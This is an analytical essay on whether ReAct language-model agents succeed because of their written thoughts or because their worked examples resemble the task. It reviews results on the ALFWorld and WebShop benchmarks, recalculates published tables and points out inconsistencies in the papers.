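# Do ReAct agents succeed because of their thoughts or because of their examples?

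## How a ReAct agent is prompted, and two explanations of its success

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is a method of prompting a large language model so that it writes short passages of reasoning, called thoughts, between its actions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced it in *ReAct* (2022). The user puts one or more worked tasks into the prompt, each showing thoughts, actions and the results of those actions, and then adds a new task in the same format. The model continues the text. A program passes each action to an environment, such as a game or a website, appends the result to the text and has the model continue again. A language model that receives the result of each action before it chooses the next is an agent.

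Yao and colleagues attributed the method's success to the thoughts. Their agents completed more household and shopping tasks when the worked examples included thoughts than when they didn't (71% against 45% of household games, in the best trial of each). They also recommended reading the thoughts to learn why an agent acted as it did. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati disputed the first claim in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025). They edited the worked examples in about a dozen ways and concluded that success depends mainly on how closely the examples resemble the new task. The success rate fell below 10% when both examples came from a different type of task.

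### The loop of thought, action and observation

Yao and colleagues start from an ordinary agent. At step t it receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ from A, the set of actions the environment accepts. It chooses according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which is a probability distribution over actions given the context. The context is the whole history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

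ReAct enlarges the set of actions to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text. An action from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment and returns no observation. It only extends the context to cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is the thought. The model then draws its next action from π(· | cₜ₊₁).

A thought can therefore affect a later action only if the model reads it back. Yao and colleagues expected this to help because working out the right action from a long history can take a lot of computation, and a thought puts an intermediate result, such as the goal's subgoals or what the agent has already done, into plain text where the model can use it. Whether the model does use it has to be tested, since the notation doesn't settle the question.

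In *ReAct Prompting*, Yao (2023) released code that runs the loop with OpenAI's GPT-3. At each turn, the program sends the model the prompt and everything that has followed it, takes the most probable continuation up to the end of the line, and treats that line as the agent's move. If the line begins with "think:", the program replaces the game's response with "OK." A thought still uses up a turn, and a run that hasn't completed the task after 49 turns counts as a failure. An agent that writes many thoughts therefore has fewer moves left for the task, a limit that the notation doesn't show.

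How often the agent writes a thought depends on the examples. For question answering, Yao and colleagues wrote examples with a thought before nearly every action. For longer household and shopping tasks, they included fewer thoughts, placed where a plan starts or changes, and left the timing of new thoughts to the model.

### ALFWorld and WebShop

Most of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it from an earlier benchmark in which a simulated robot does housework from camera images. The game describes a room in words, and the agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" or "open fridge 1". There are six types of task: put an object somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, clean an object and put it somewhere, heat one, cool one, or put two objects in the same place. The usual test consists of 134 games set in rooms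 that do not appear in the training games. The number of games per type ranges from 17 for placing two objects to 31 for cleaning.

The opening description lists the furniture and appliances but not what is in or on them. To find a mug, the agent has to go from place to place and open whatever is closed. If the game does not recognise a command, or the command cannot work at that moment, the game prints only "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues noticed that an agent which always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same mistake, because it has learned nothing new from the failure. They had their own trained agent try alternative commands after a failure, but the ReAct agents had no such help.

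WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 instructions written by people. Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, built it with Howard Chen, John Yang and Karthik Narasimhan and described it in *WebShop* (2022). An instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. The agent searches, clicks on products and options, and buys one item. Its score is the share of the requested attributes that the item has, and the run succeeds only if the item has all of them. The ReAct prompt for WebShop contains a single example, the purchase of a three-ounce citrus deodorant. WebShop has no task types like ALFWorld's, so it is harder to define a matching example.

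### One household task, step by step

Yao and colleagues printed a complete run in which the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. A ReAct prompt for such a task begins with a fixed header: "Interact with a household to solve a task. Here are two examples." Two worked cleaning tasks follow. The new task, or query, comes after the words "Here is the task" and consists of a description of a kitchen and the instruction about the knife.

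In one of the worked examples for cleaning tasks, the agent has to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The example opens with a thought that divides the task into finding the lettuce, cleaning it at the sink basin and putting it on the table. A second thought lists likely places to find a lettuce, starting with the fridge. The agent then issues commands to work through the list, adding a short thought each time it completes a stage.

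The knife run goes the same way. The agent first writes a thought that it needs to find and take a knife, clean it with the sink basin and put it on the countertop. Its second thought lists likely places, with cabinets first, then drawers, then countertops, and proposes starting with cabinet 1. The program answers "OK" to both thoughts. The agent then visits six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops in that order. Six of the cabinets and drawers are closed, and it opens none of them. It finds a knife on the second countertop, writes that it should take the knife, and takes it. It then writes that it should go to the sink and clean the knife, and does both. In its last thought, it gives countertop 1 as the destination, and two more commands complete the task. The whole run takes 5 thoughts and 16 commands.

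The transcript would look the same whether the agent worked out a plan or filled in a template. Each thought describes what the agent does next, as a plan would. But the thoughts also match those in the lettuce example except for the nouns, and even the odd tense of "Now I find a knife" is the same.

The household prompt also contains no list of valid commands. The question-answering prompt in Yao's repository explains its three actions (search, look up, finish) before the first example. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that lists ten commands, including those for heating, cooling and cleaning. In the original set-up, only the examples show the agent that "clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1" is a legal command, that every object carries a number, and that one puts things "in/on" a table. The examples therefore demonstrate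 both how to solve the task and how to word commands.

The program reads the task type from the name of the game file and loads two examples of that type, so an agent that has to clean something has always just read two demonstrations of cleaning. Yao and colleagues called this a task-specific setup and adopted it from Shridhar and colleagues. Bhambri and colleagues objected that nobody had justified the choice, but kept the template, without a command list, for their own tests.

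### Two explanations and what they predict

To find out what the thoughts contribute, Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with an Act-only prompt, which has the same examples with every thought deleted. (The printed Act-only cleaning example still has one thought, after the lettuce is clean, but this oversight may not have been in the experiments.) On the knife game, the Act-only agent found the knife on its second move and took it. Then it went to the wrong countertop, tried to clean the knife with a sink that was elsewhere, got "Nothing happens", and went round the countertops repeating the same commands until the run ended. Yao and colleagues argue that a thought would have identified the trip to the sink as the next step. They may be right, but the printed Act-only example also shows a trip to the sink right before the cleaning command, and the agent did not copy it.

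Yao and colleagues favour the explanation that the agent succeeds because it writes thoughts, which it uses to break the goal into parts, keep track of progress and apply common sense about where things are. Bhambri and colleagues favour the explanation that the model does something close to retrieval. It finds a solved task in its prompt that resembles the query and reproduces the solution, including the thoughts, with small changes. The table shows what should happen to the success rate (the percentage of tasks completed) if the simple form of each explanation is correct.

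| Change to the examples | If success comes from the thoughts | If success comes from similarity between examples and query |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the thoughts | Success falls, because the agent has no written plan or record | Little change, because the commands still show the solution |
| Move all thoughts to the beginning | Success falls if thoughts must respond to what the agent finds, but not if an opening plan is enough | Little change |
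| Empty the thoughts, for instance by replacing each with advice to take a deep breath | Success falls about as far as it does after deletion | Little change |
| Use examples of a different task type | A moderate fall, because the agent can reason from one chore to another | A steep fall |

Moving the thoughts is the weakest of these tests, because the agent still has them. If the agent's score fell, that would be evidence for interleaving thoughts with actions. If the score held steady, a plan made at the start could still provide all the benefit.

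Results from mismatched examples are hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't list the available commands. Suppose an agent reads two examples of putting things on shelves and then has to heat an egg. The examples don't show it how to solve the task or give it the command for heating, which appears nowhere else in the prompt. Bhambri and colleagues expected a reasoning agent to cope because ALFWorld tasks share up to 80% of their actions, but the agent may be unable to guess the rest. The similarity explanation predicts a steep fall in success after a mismatch, but the same fall would occur if the agent reasoned well and didn't know the commands.

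Both explanations can be true. An agent might need a matching example to learn how cleaning works, and a thought to keep track of whether it has cleaned the knife yet. Deleting the thoughts or mismatching the examples would then hurt its performance. The examples may also work partly through the thoughts. If the agent models its thoughts on those in the examples, a well-matched example would lead to a suitable thought, which would lead to the right command.

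An experimenter would have to vary both the thoughts and the match between examples and query to separate their contributions. Let S(T, M) be the success rate, where T = 1 if the examples contain thoughts, M = 1 if they match the query, and each is 0 otherwise. Thoughts change the success rate by S(1, 1) − S(0, 1) with matching examples and by S(1, 0) − S(0, 0) with mismatched ones. The difference between these two quantities shows how much the effect of thoughts depends on the match. If agents with mismatched examples fail nearly every game, however, the second quantity will be close to zero whatever the thoughts contribute, because removing thoughts can't noticeably lower a success rate that is already near zero.

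### Editing the examples and swapping the thought

All the changes in the table are to the examples, not to the agent's own thoughts. The 2022 notation leaves out the examples. If E stands for the examples and τ for the thought the agent has just written, the next action comes from π(a | E, cₜ, τ).

An experimenter who edits the examples replaces E before the run starts. The agent then writes different thoughts, or none. Bhambri and colleagues found that their agents wrote no thoughts when the examples had none. The agent also chooses different commands and sees different rooms. By the tenth turn, E, cₜ and τ may all differ from what they would have been with the original examples, but the experimenter measures only the success rate under each prompt.

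In a thought swap, the experimenter stops the agent at one moment, keeps E and cₜ fixed, and replaces the thought τ with another thought τ′. The experimenter then compares π(a | E, cₜ, τ) with π(a | E, cₜ, τ′), and any difference in the next action must come from the thought. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, did this with two small open models that have a built-in reasoning mode. The agents had to move files while keeping track of which ones were locked. When given reasoning written for a history in which one file's lock was different, the agents acted on that reasoning even though it contradicted their actual history.

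The ReAct paper contains a rough forerunner. A run on a household task had failed after the agent wrote a false thought at turn 17. A person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a thought at turn 23, and the agent then completed the task. Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post also titled *ReAct*, presented such editing as a new way for people and machines to work together. The edited run is weak evidence about thoughts because it is a single run and the hints gave the agent information it had not found itself.

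Editing the examples shows whether thoughts raise the score, whereas a swap shows whether they influence the action, which they can do without helping. On the same knife game, Yao and colleagues tested a variant of ReAct whose thoughts only restate the current goal. The agent wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up the unwashed knife, put it on the countertop and then kept repeating the same command while the game printed "Nothing happens". Yao and colleagues suspected that the wording had led the model to treat the knife as already clean. If they were right, the thought strongly influenced the agent's actions and caused it to lose the game.

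Conversely, thoughts might steer every move an agent makes without changing its success rate, if the agent would have found equally good moves without them. If an experimenter deletes the thoughts from the examples and success doesn't drop, the agent can do without thoughts. But the experimenter would have to intervene on the thoughts themselves to learn whether the agent was following them when it had them.

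## The original test: ReAct prompts against prompts without thoughts

Yao and colleagues ran their household experiment on PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. For each of ALFWorld's six task types, they picked three training games at random, and a person wrote thoughts into the solution of each.

Each prompt contains two of the three examples. Since their order may matter, there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible prompts per task type, and Yao and colleagues used all of them in six trials of 134 unseen games each. The Act-only prompts used the same pairs, so in each trial both agents' prompts contained the same rooms, commands and solutions in the same order. Both agents also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so chance had almost no effect on the result.

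Newer models have long since replaced PaLM-540B, which dates from 2022. Its scores still matter as the evidence for the original claim about thoughts, but they don't show what agents can do today.

### The advantage of thoughts in ALFWorld

ReAct agents completed 71% of the games in their best trial, 57% on average and 48% in their worst. The best Act-only trial reached 45%, so the worst set of examples with thoughts did better than the best set without them. Across six matched comparisons, ReAct's relative gain over Act-only ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%.

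Yao and colleagues didn't publish the Act-only average, but dividing 57 by 1.62 gives an estimate of about 35%. Thoughts would then have added about 22 percentage points in a typical trial. For PaLM-540B, this contradicts the simple similarity explanation, which predicts little change.

It is less certain why the Act-only agents did so badly. Yao and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that these agents failed to divide goals into subgoals, or lost track of the state of the room. The knife game fits that description, but the agent in that game also spent most of its turns in a loop of failed commands, and greedy decoding makes such loops hard to leave. Shridhar and colleagues had measured the effect of loops on their own trained agent, BUTLER, which completed 37% of the unseen games when it could try alternative wordings after a failed command, and 22% when it couldn't. An Act-only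 agent with the same help might have done better without writing any thoughts, but the ReAct paper doesn't include that test.

BUTLER was also the outside competitor. Yao and colleagues reported that ReAct scored 71% after reading two examples, while BUTLER scored 37% after training on about 100,000 demonstrations. The comparison favoured ReAct in one respect, because the 37% belongs to a single BUTLER trained on all six task types together, whereas the ReAct agent always read examples of the type it was about to face. Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate BUTLER for each type. Their scores on the unseen games add up to 69 of 134, or 51%, which is higher than the worst ReAct trial. Specialising in one type of task evidently helped BUTLER a lot, even though it wrote no thoughts.

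### The effect of changing two examples

ReAct's best and worst trials differ by 23 points, or about 31 of the 134 games. The model, the games and the decoding stayed the same across trials, and only the choice and order of the two examples changed.

Yao and colleagues described ReAct's performance as "robust to prompt selections". ReAct did outperform the agent without thoughts whichever examples both read, but the gap in success rate between its best and worst trials was about as large as the average benefit of the thoughts. That gap is between the extremes of six trials, however, so it is larger than the typical difference between two of them.

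All of these examples matched the task type, so the spread must come from smaller differences. In one of the examples for putting an object somewhere, the agent finds a spray bottle in the second cabinet it tries. In another, the agent searches seven places before it finds an apple in the garbage can. A model might search more persistently after reading the apple example. It might also imitate whichever example it read last. The six individual scores would help distinguish these possibilities, because each pair of examples appears in both orders, but Yao and colleagues published only the best, the average and the worst.

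### A discrepancy in the results table

The published results by task type are inconsistent with the published totals. The table below gives the percentage of games completed. The inner-monologue column shows results for a variant of ReAct with poorer thoughts. The last row was calculated for this report and isn't in the paper.

| Task type | Games | Act-only, best of 6 | ReAct, average | ReAct, best of 6 | Inner-monologue variant, best of 6 |
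|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 88 | 65 | 92 | 62 |
| Examine under a lamp | 18 | 72 | 55 | 78 | 39 |
| Clean and put | 31 | 42 | 39 | 58 | 68 |
| Heat and put | 23 | 74 | 83 | 96 | 87 |
| Cool and put | 21 | 67 | 76 | 86 | 57 |
| Put two objects | 17 | 41 | 24 | 41 | 33 |
| All games, as published | 134 | 45 | 57 | 71 | 53 |
| All games, recalculated from the rows above | 134 | 63 | 57 | 75 | 60 |

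The recalculation turns each percentage back into a number of games. Act-only agents, for example, completed 21 of 24 games of the simplest type and 13 of 31 cleaning games. Across all six types, they completed 85 of 134 games, or 63%, compared with 101, or 75%, in ReAct's best column. The number of games of each type comes from Shridhar and colleagues, and *EVOKE* (2026), a study that trains agents on ALFWorld, lists the same numbers. *EVOKE* also distinguishes the share of all games completed from the plain average of the six types' success rates, but the choice of measure doesn't explain the discrepancy, since the plain averages are 64% for Act-only and 75% for ReAct.

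ReAct's average column, by contrast, reproduces the published 57%. So the weights are right and the trouble lies in the "best of 6" columns. The likeliest explanation is that each entry comes from the best prompt for that task type, while the total comes from the best single trial across all types. (The 33% in the last column is odd in another way, since no whole number of games out of 17 gives that percentage.)

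If so, the advantage of thoughts depends heavily on how one picks the prompts. ReAct leads by 26 points if one compares the best trials, but by 12 if one compares the best prompts for each task type. An Act-only agent with the best examples for each type would beat a ReAct agent with average ones, by 63% to 57%.

There is a case for either comparison. A trial groups six unrelated prompts. Yao's released GPT-3 code loads the examples with the same two numbers for every task type, but the numbers are only labels, so cleaning example 1 has no connection with heating example 1. With different numbering, the best Act-only trial could have scored well above 45%. But choosing a winner separately for each type, after seeing the results and on as few as 17 games, inflates both methods' scores. Averages avoid both problems, and the average gap is still large, at roughly 22 points.

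Thoughts seem to have helped mostly in tasks that involved cleaning, heating or cooling, which account for 14 of the 16 extra games that ReAct completed with its best prompts. In those tasks the agent has to do something to the object between finding it and putting it down, which is the step that the Act-only agent got wrong with the knife. But placing two objects also takes several stages, and both methods completed 7 of 17 of those games. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

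### Thoughts that only restate the goal

Deleting thoughts removes both their content and the act of writing them. To test whether the content matters, Yao and colleagues built the inner-monologue variant, named after Inner Monologue, an earlier method for controlling robots in which the text between actions describes what the robot observes and what remains to be done. The variant uses the same worked games but replaces the thoughts with more frequent ones that only break down the current goal or name the current subgoal. The new thoughts leave out any reasoning about whether a subgoal is complete, which one comes next, or where an object might be.

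Agents with the inner-monologue prompts completed 53% of the games in the best trial and 48% on average, compared with 71% and 57% for ordinary ReAct. They beat the Act-only agents' 45% when whole trials are compared. But with the best prompt for each task type, the recalculated totals are 60% for the inner-monologue agents and 63% for Act-only, so restating the goal may not have helped at all.

Yao and colleagues attributed the variant's failures to what its thoughts left out. The agents often misjudged when a subgoal was finished or what came next, and many struggled to work out where an object would be. The results for examining an object under a lamp fit this account. The agent has to find both, and the best score fell from 78% to 39%.

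Cleaning games are the exception. The inner-monologue agents completed 59% of them on average, and the ReAct agents only 39%. Yao and colleagues printed the knife game to show how the inner-monologue variant fails. It illustrates a real mistake, but it is a cleaning game, the one task type in which the variant did better than ReAct.

The inner-monologue variant also changes both the content and the number of thoughts. In the printed lettuce example, the ReAct version has five thoughts and the inner-monologue version has nine, for the same eight commands. If a thought used up a turn in the PaLM runs, as it does in the GPT-3 code, the inner-monologue agents had fewer turns left for searching. Their lower score could be due to poorer thoughts, more frequent thoughts, or both. A cleaner test would have kept the number and position of the thoughts fixed and changed only their content.

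### WebShop

In the shopping experiment, each agent followed 500 test instructions. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of them and the Act-only agent on 30.1%. Their average scores, which count partial matches, were closer, at 66.6 and 62.3, so thoughts seem to have helped most with getting the last details right. Two agents trained on human purchases, one of them also with reinforcement learning, succeeded about as often as the Act-only agent, at 29.1% and 28.7%. Expert human shoppers succeeded on 59.6%.

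Yao and colleagues give an example in which both agents were told to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The Act-only agent clicked on the first search result, a pack of 100 strawberry and banana crisps for $85, bought it at once, and scored 0.125. The ReAct agent wrote a thought comparing the first three results. It chose the third, which came in apple cinnamon and in packs of sixteen, and got full marks.

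In its next thought, however, the agent gives the wrong size, a pack of six, and calls the item good to buy. It then clicks on the pack of sixteen, which is the right choice. This mismatch is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that people can inspect thoughts to understand the basis of an agent's decisions.

The deodorant example in the prompt shows another problem with deleting thoughts. In both versions of the example, the shopper clicks on the first search result, but only the ReAct version includes a thought explaining that the first two results are bright citrus deodorants under $50. Without that thought, the example could just as well teach the model to click on whatever comes first, as the Act-only agent did in the banana chip run. The ReAct agent has the advantage of both writing its own thoughts and having read someone else's explanation of how to choose. Because the comparison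 removes both at once, we can't tell how much each contributes.

### The GPT-3 result

Yao and colleagues also ran the ReAct prompts on GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). It completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 70.9% for PaLM-540B. They suggested that GPT-3 might have done better because it was trained to follow human instructions. On WebShop, GPT-3 did worse than PaLM-540B, with a success rate of 35.8%, according to the results Yao published with the code.

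The higher ALFWorld figure shows that ReAct works on a second model, but not that the thoughts were responsible. Neither publication gives an Act-only score for GPT-3 on these tasks. The run also used only the set of examples that had worked best for PaLM-540B, so it didn't test whether GPT-3 was equally sensitive to which examples were used. Some later attempts to reproduce the advantage of thoughts on other models failed.

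### What the comparison held fixed

The ALFWorld experiment measures S(1, 1) − S(0, 1), the effect of thoughts when the examples match the task. The evidence for this effect in PaLM-540B is good, because it appeared in all six trials and the average gain was large. But no trial used examples from a different type of task, such as cleaning examples for a heating task, so S(1, 0) and S(0, 0) are unknown. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether thoughts would make up for unsuitable examples or be useless with them.

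In WebShop the match between example and task did vary, because every prompt used the same example about buying deodorant, whether the instruction was for a similar product or for a nightstand. Yao and colleagues did not break down the results by how close the instruction was to the example. Nor did they do so for trivia questions and fact-checking, where all the questions in a benchmark shared a fixed set of examples. Thoughts added only about two points on these benchmarks (27.4% against 25.7% on the trivia questions, 60.9% against 58.9% on fact-checking). Comparing these gains with those on housework can't show whether thoughts help less when the examples fit less closely, because looking up facts differs from housework in too many other ways.

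*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the critique by Bhambri and colleagues, states the suspicion more strongly. It concludes that ReAct's benefits are present when someone can select examples for the particular task. The ALFWorld experiment always used examples selected this way, so its results are compatible with the criticism, but they are equally compatible with an agent that reasons well and would also have worked with other examples.

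## Moving, replacing and removing the thoughts in the examples

To find out what the thoughts contribute, Bhambri and colleagues kept using examples of the same task type as the query and edited only the text between the commands. They ran most of the household games in April and May 2024 and presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. The final version, published in May 2025, added shopping tasks and an Act-only comparison.

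Four models produced usable results in ALFWorld: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B completed no games with any prompt. The two GPT-3.5 models were meant to play all 134 unseen games. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60, ten of each type, because they cost more to run. All the models ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

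Every Claude model scored 0% with the original ReAct prompt, so Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction before the query telling the model to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. Because the prompts differ, the Claude models' scores can be compared with one another, but less safely with those of the GPT models. The drop shows that a few words about format can affect a model's success rate more than most of the edits to its thoughts.

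### Six edits to the apple example

Bhambri and colleagues illustrate their edits with one worked example, in which the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. In the ReAct version, one thought lists likely places to look, and another names the next step after the agent finds the apple. The table shows this example in the Act-only prompt and after each of the six edits.

| Prompt | The apple example in this prompt |
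|---|---|
| Act-only | Commands and results, no thoughts |
| Opening plan | A single thought before the first command, with the goal, the likely places and the later steps ("Once I find an apple, next I need to take it") |
| Anonymised plan | The same single thought, with "the object" for the apple and "the desired location" for the side table |
| Placebo | Three thoughts, each with the advice to take a deep breath and work step by step |
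| Reversed order | Thoughts in their usual places with the sentences swapped, so that "Next, I need to take the apple" precedes "Now I find an apple" |
| Failures | Two added commands that cannot work, such as putting the apple on the side table before picking it up, each with the response "Nothing happens" |
| Explained failures | The same two failed commands, each with a thought giving the reason for the failure |

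Bhambri and colleagues describe the failures edit as inserting two invalid commands, but the printed example also contains no thoughts. This makes it an Act-only example with two mistakes, so it can't show whether the content of thoughts matters. The explained version has two thoughts, and neither is about what to do next.

The opening plan has a similar problem. Yao's repository has two files of household prompts, and the ALFWorld code loads the one in which the apple example has four thoughts, starting with an outline of the whole task. The ReAct example that Bhambri and colleagues printed matches the other file and has only two thoughts, without the outline, but their opening plan includes it. If the ReAct agents read the printed example, the edit added information as well as moving it. The paper is inconsistent about which version they read, because a sample run in its appendix lists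 the one with four thoughts.

### Results on the household games

The table gives the percentage of games completed with each prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Opening plan | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Anonymised plan | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
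| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Bhambri and colleagues argue that agents don't need to alternate thoughts with actions, because the opening plan did better than ReAct with all three OpenAI models and only a little worse with Claude. They also argue that if the content of the thoughts mattered, the placebo should have made performance collapse, and with the GPT models it didn't. They conclude that thoughts affect an agent's performance only slightly and that ReAct's success comes instead from the similarity between the examples and the query.

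Some of their statements don't fit this table. They claim that both versions of the opening plan beat ReAct with every OpenAI model, but the anonymised plan only tied with ReAct on GPT-3.5-Instruct and GPT-4-0613. They also claim that the failure prompts improved the GPT models, but GPT-3.5-Instruct did worse with both. The claim about failure prompts fitted the first version of the paper better. In that version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score was 44.7%, which one failure prompt beat and the other equalled. The final version raised that score to 50.7% but kept the wording.

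### GPT-4 did much better without thoughts

GPT-4 completed 42 of 60 games with the Act-only prompt and 16 with the ReAct prompt. ReAct therefore has no advantage for this model that could be attributed to the thoughts or to anything else, and the Act-only prompt is the better choice for GPT-4 in this set-up.

GPT-4 completed 26 more games without the reasoning, so the thoughts appear to have done harm. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model ignores them. Bhambri and colleagues argue that a model which doesn't use its reasoning to make decisions shouldn't be affected by a change in the reasoning's order. By the same logic, it shouldn't be affected when the reasoning is removed.

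GPT-4 completed at least 60% of games with the two prompts that contain no thoughts, and at most 40% with the six that do. Even with the placebo, it completed 20 fewer games than with the Act-only prompt. Bhambri and colleagues may well be right that the content of the thoughts made little difference to GPT-4, but most of the drop in its score seems to come from writing thoughts at all.

It isn't clear why. Thoughts use up turns here too, because Bhambri and colleagues reused that part of the ReAct program unchanged. But this can't easily explain the 40% with the opening plan, because an agent that follows those examples writes only one thought per game. Perhaps GPT-4, which OpenAI trained for conversation, tends to keep writing prose once it has started.

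A run in the paper's appendix shows how thoughts might make an agent fail. The ReAct agent, whose model the paper doesn't name, had to put a pencil on a shelf. Once it had the pencil, it wrote that shelf 1 was empty and that it therefore needed another shelf. It then rejected shelf 2 because there was a mug on it. After more thoughts of this kind, it concluded that it couldn't put the pencil anywhere in the room, and it failed the task. With the opening plan, the agent wrote one thought and completed the same task. The appendix leaves out the commands between the thoughts, so the ReAct agent may have been inventing reasons for commands that had already failed. If it hadn't tried shelf 1 before it wrote that it needed another shelf, that thought caused the failure.

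Another weakness of the GPT-4 evidence is that its Act-only score comes from one set of 60 games. The paper also lists scores for an older model, GPT-4-0314, but none for Act-only. The paper's first version attributed these same scores to GPT-4-0613. In the final version, the two GPT-4 models have identical scores for the placebo, the reversed order and the explained failures. This could be a coincidence, but it leaves some doubt about which model produced which score.

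### Claude did worse when its thoughts lost their content

Claude completed 34 of 60 games with the ReAct prompt, 26 with the Act-only prompt and 18 with the placebo. We would expect the fall from 34 to 18 if the agent had been using the content of its thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues report the decline but don't make an exception for it in their general conclusion.

The results of the other edits are consistent with this. Claude completed between 28 and 34 games with the four prompts whose thoughts contain some plan for the task (ReAct, reversed order and the two opening plans). It completed 18 with the placebo and 18 with the explained failures. With the failures prompt, which has no thoughts, it completed 32, almost as many as with ReAct. So Claude did worse with unhelpful thoughts than with none, and not clearly better with helpful ones.

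The two failure prompts make a cleaner comparison than most of the others because their printed examples differ only in the two explanatory thoughts. Claude and GPT-4 each succeeded in 14 fewer games when those thoughts were added, perhaps because agents learn from the examples to comment on mistakes rather than to plan. In the sample run with explained failures, every printed thought gives a reason why a command had no effect, although that agent completed its task.

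The placebo also lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's success, but by less than Claude's. GPT-3.5-Instruct completed 68 of 134 games with ReAct, 59 with Act-only and 55 with the placebo. Across the four models, the placebo lowered success in the two that did better with ReAct than with Act-only, and raised it slightly in the two that did worse. This pattern would arise if the content of the thoughts explained any advantage ReAct has. But four models are too few to establish this, and only Claude's success fell by a large amount.

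### An opening plan is still a thought

The opening plan keeps the content of the thoughts, so it tests only their position, and here the results favour Bhambri and colleagues. No OpenAI model did worse when the thoughts moved, and Claude won four fewer of its 60 games. ALFWorld suits advance planning because its rooms change only when the agent acts. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that the edit wouldn't be possible in an environment that changes by itself.

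Compared with the Act-only prompt, though, the opening plan raised success from 34.3% to 46.6% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 44% to 61.9% with GPT-3.5-Instruct and from 43.3% to 50% with Claude. Only GPT-4 did worse with the plan. The gain for GPT-3.5-Instruct is 24 games out of 134, which is good evidence that a written plan helped. The paper set out to refute the original explanation, but this result supports at least the part that says agents benefit from breaking the goal into steps in writing.

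Anonymising the plan lowered all four models' scores by 3 to 13 points. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that thoughts naming specific objects and places give the model more useful information. This explanation is sensible, but it implies that the content of thoughts matters after all.

An agent can still succeed when its thoughts contain very little information. In the pencil task, the agent with the anonymised examples copied the thought in them almost word for word, writing that it needed to find "the object" and put it on "the desired location". It completed the task, so it must have taken the pencil and the shelf from the query. The thought could only have helped with the order of the steps, which the commands in the examples already showed.

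### How large the uncertainty is

Bhambri and colleagues published 95% confidence intervals for the edited prompts, but not for ReAct or Act-only, the two scores that matter in every comparison. The intervals they did publish are wrong. For a success rate p measured on n games, the usual approximate interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Claude with the placebo, p is 0.30 and the published interval is 21.0% to 39.0%, which the formula gives when n is 100. But Claude played 60 games, so the interval should be 18.4% to 41.6%. The published intervals for the other models also fit 100 games, so the intervals are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude and too wide for a model that played 134 games.

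The quantity of interest is the difference between two prompts. If they have success rates p₁ and p₂ on n games each, its interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Claude loses 27 points when the placebo replaces ReAct, with an interval of 10 to 44. GPT-4 gains 10 points from the same change, but its interval runs from a loss of 7 to a gain of 27, so the true effect could be zero or a moderate loss. The clearest placebo result therefore goes against Bhambri and colleagues' conclusion. The table has 24 comparisons between ReAct and an edited prompt, so one would probably look significant by chance, but chance would rarely produce a difference as large as Claude's.

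The same calculation gives intervals of 27 to 59 points for GPT-4's loss from Act-only to ReAct, and 6 to 30 points for GPT-3.5-Instruct's gain from Act-only to the opening plan. All four intervals treat the games under the two prompts as separate samples. If the agents played the same games each time, comparing results game by game would be more precise.

Such intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of examples. In the original experiment, PaLM-540B's success rate varied by up to 23 points depending on which two matching examples were in the prompt and in what order. Bhambri and colleagues used a fixed pair for each task type, so a 10-point difference between two prompts could disappear or reverse with another pair.

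GPT-3.5-Turbo may have played only 60 games, not 134, with some of the prompts. Two of its scores, 46.6% and 41.6%, don't match any whole number of games out of 134, but they match 28 and 25 out of 60 if the percentages were cut off after one decimal place instead of rounded.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it isn't even clear whether thoughts help or hurt. Bhambri and colleagues found an average of 27.6% with ReAct and 34.3% with Act-only. On the same benchmark, Jovan Cvijanović (2025) found 59% and 43%, an advantage for thoughts like the one in the original ReAct paper. His two-page reproduction, written for a summer-school application, doesn't specify the model version or the number of trials behind the averages, so it can't overturn the larger study.

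### Invalid commands after a thought

Bhambri and colleagues also measured how often an agent's next command after a thought was invalid. The rate was about 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers take this as a sign that the models can't act on their thoughts.

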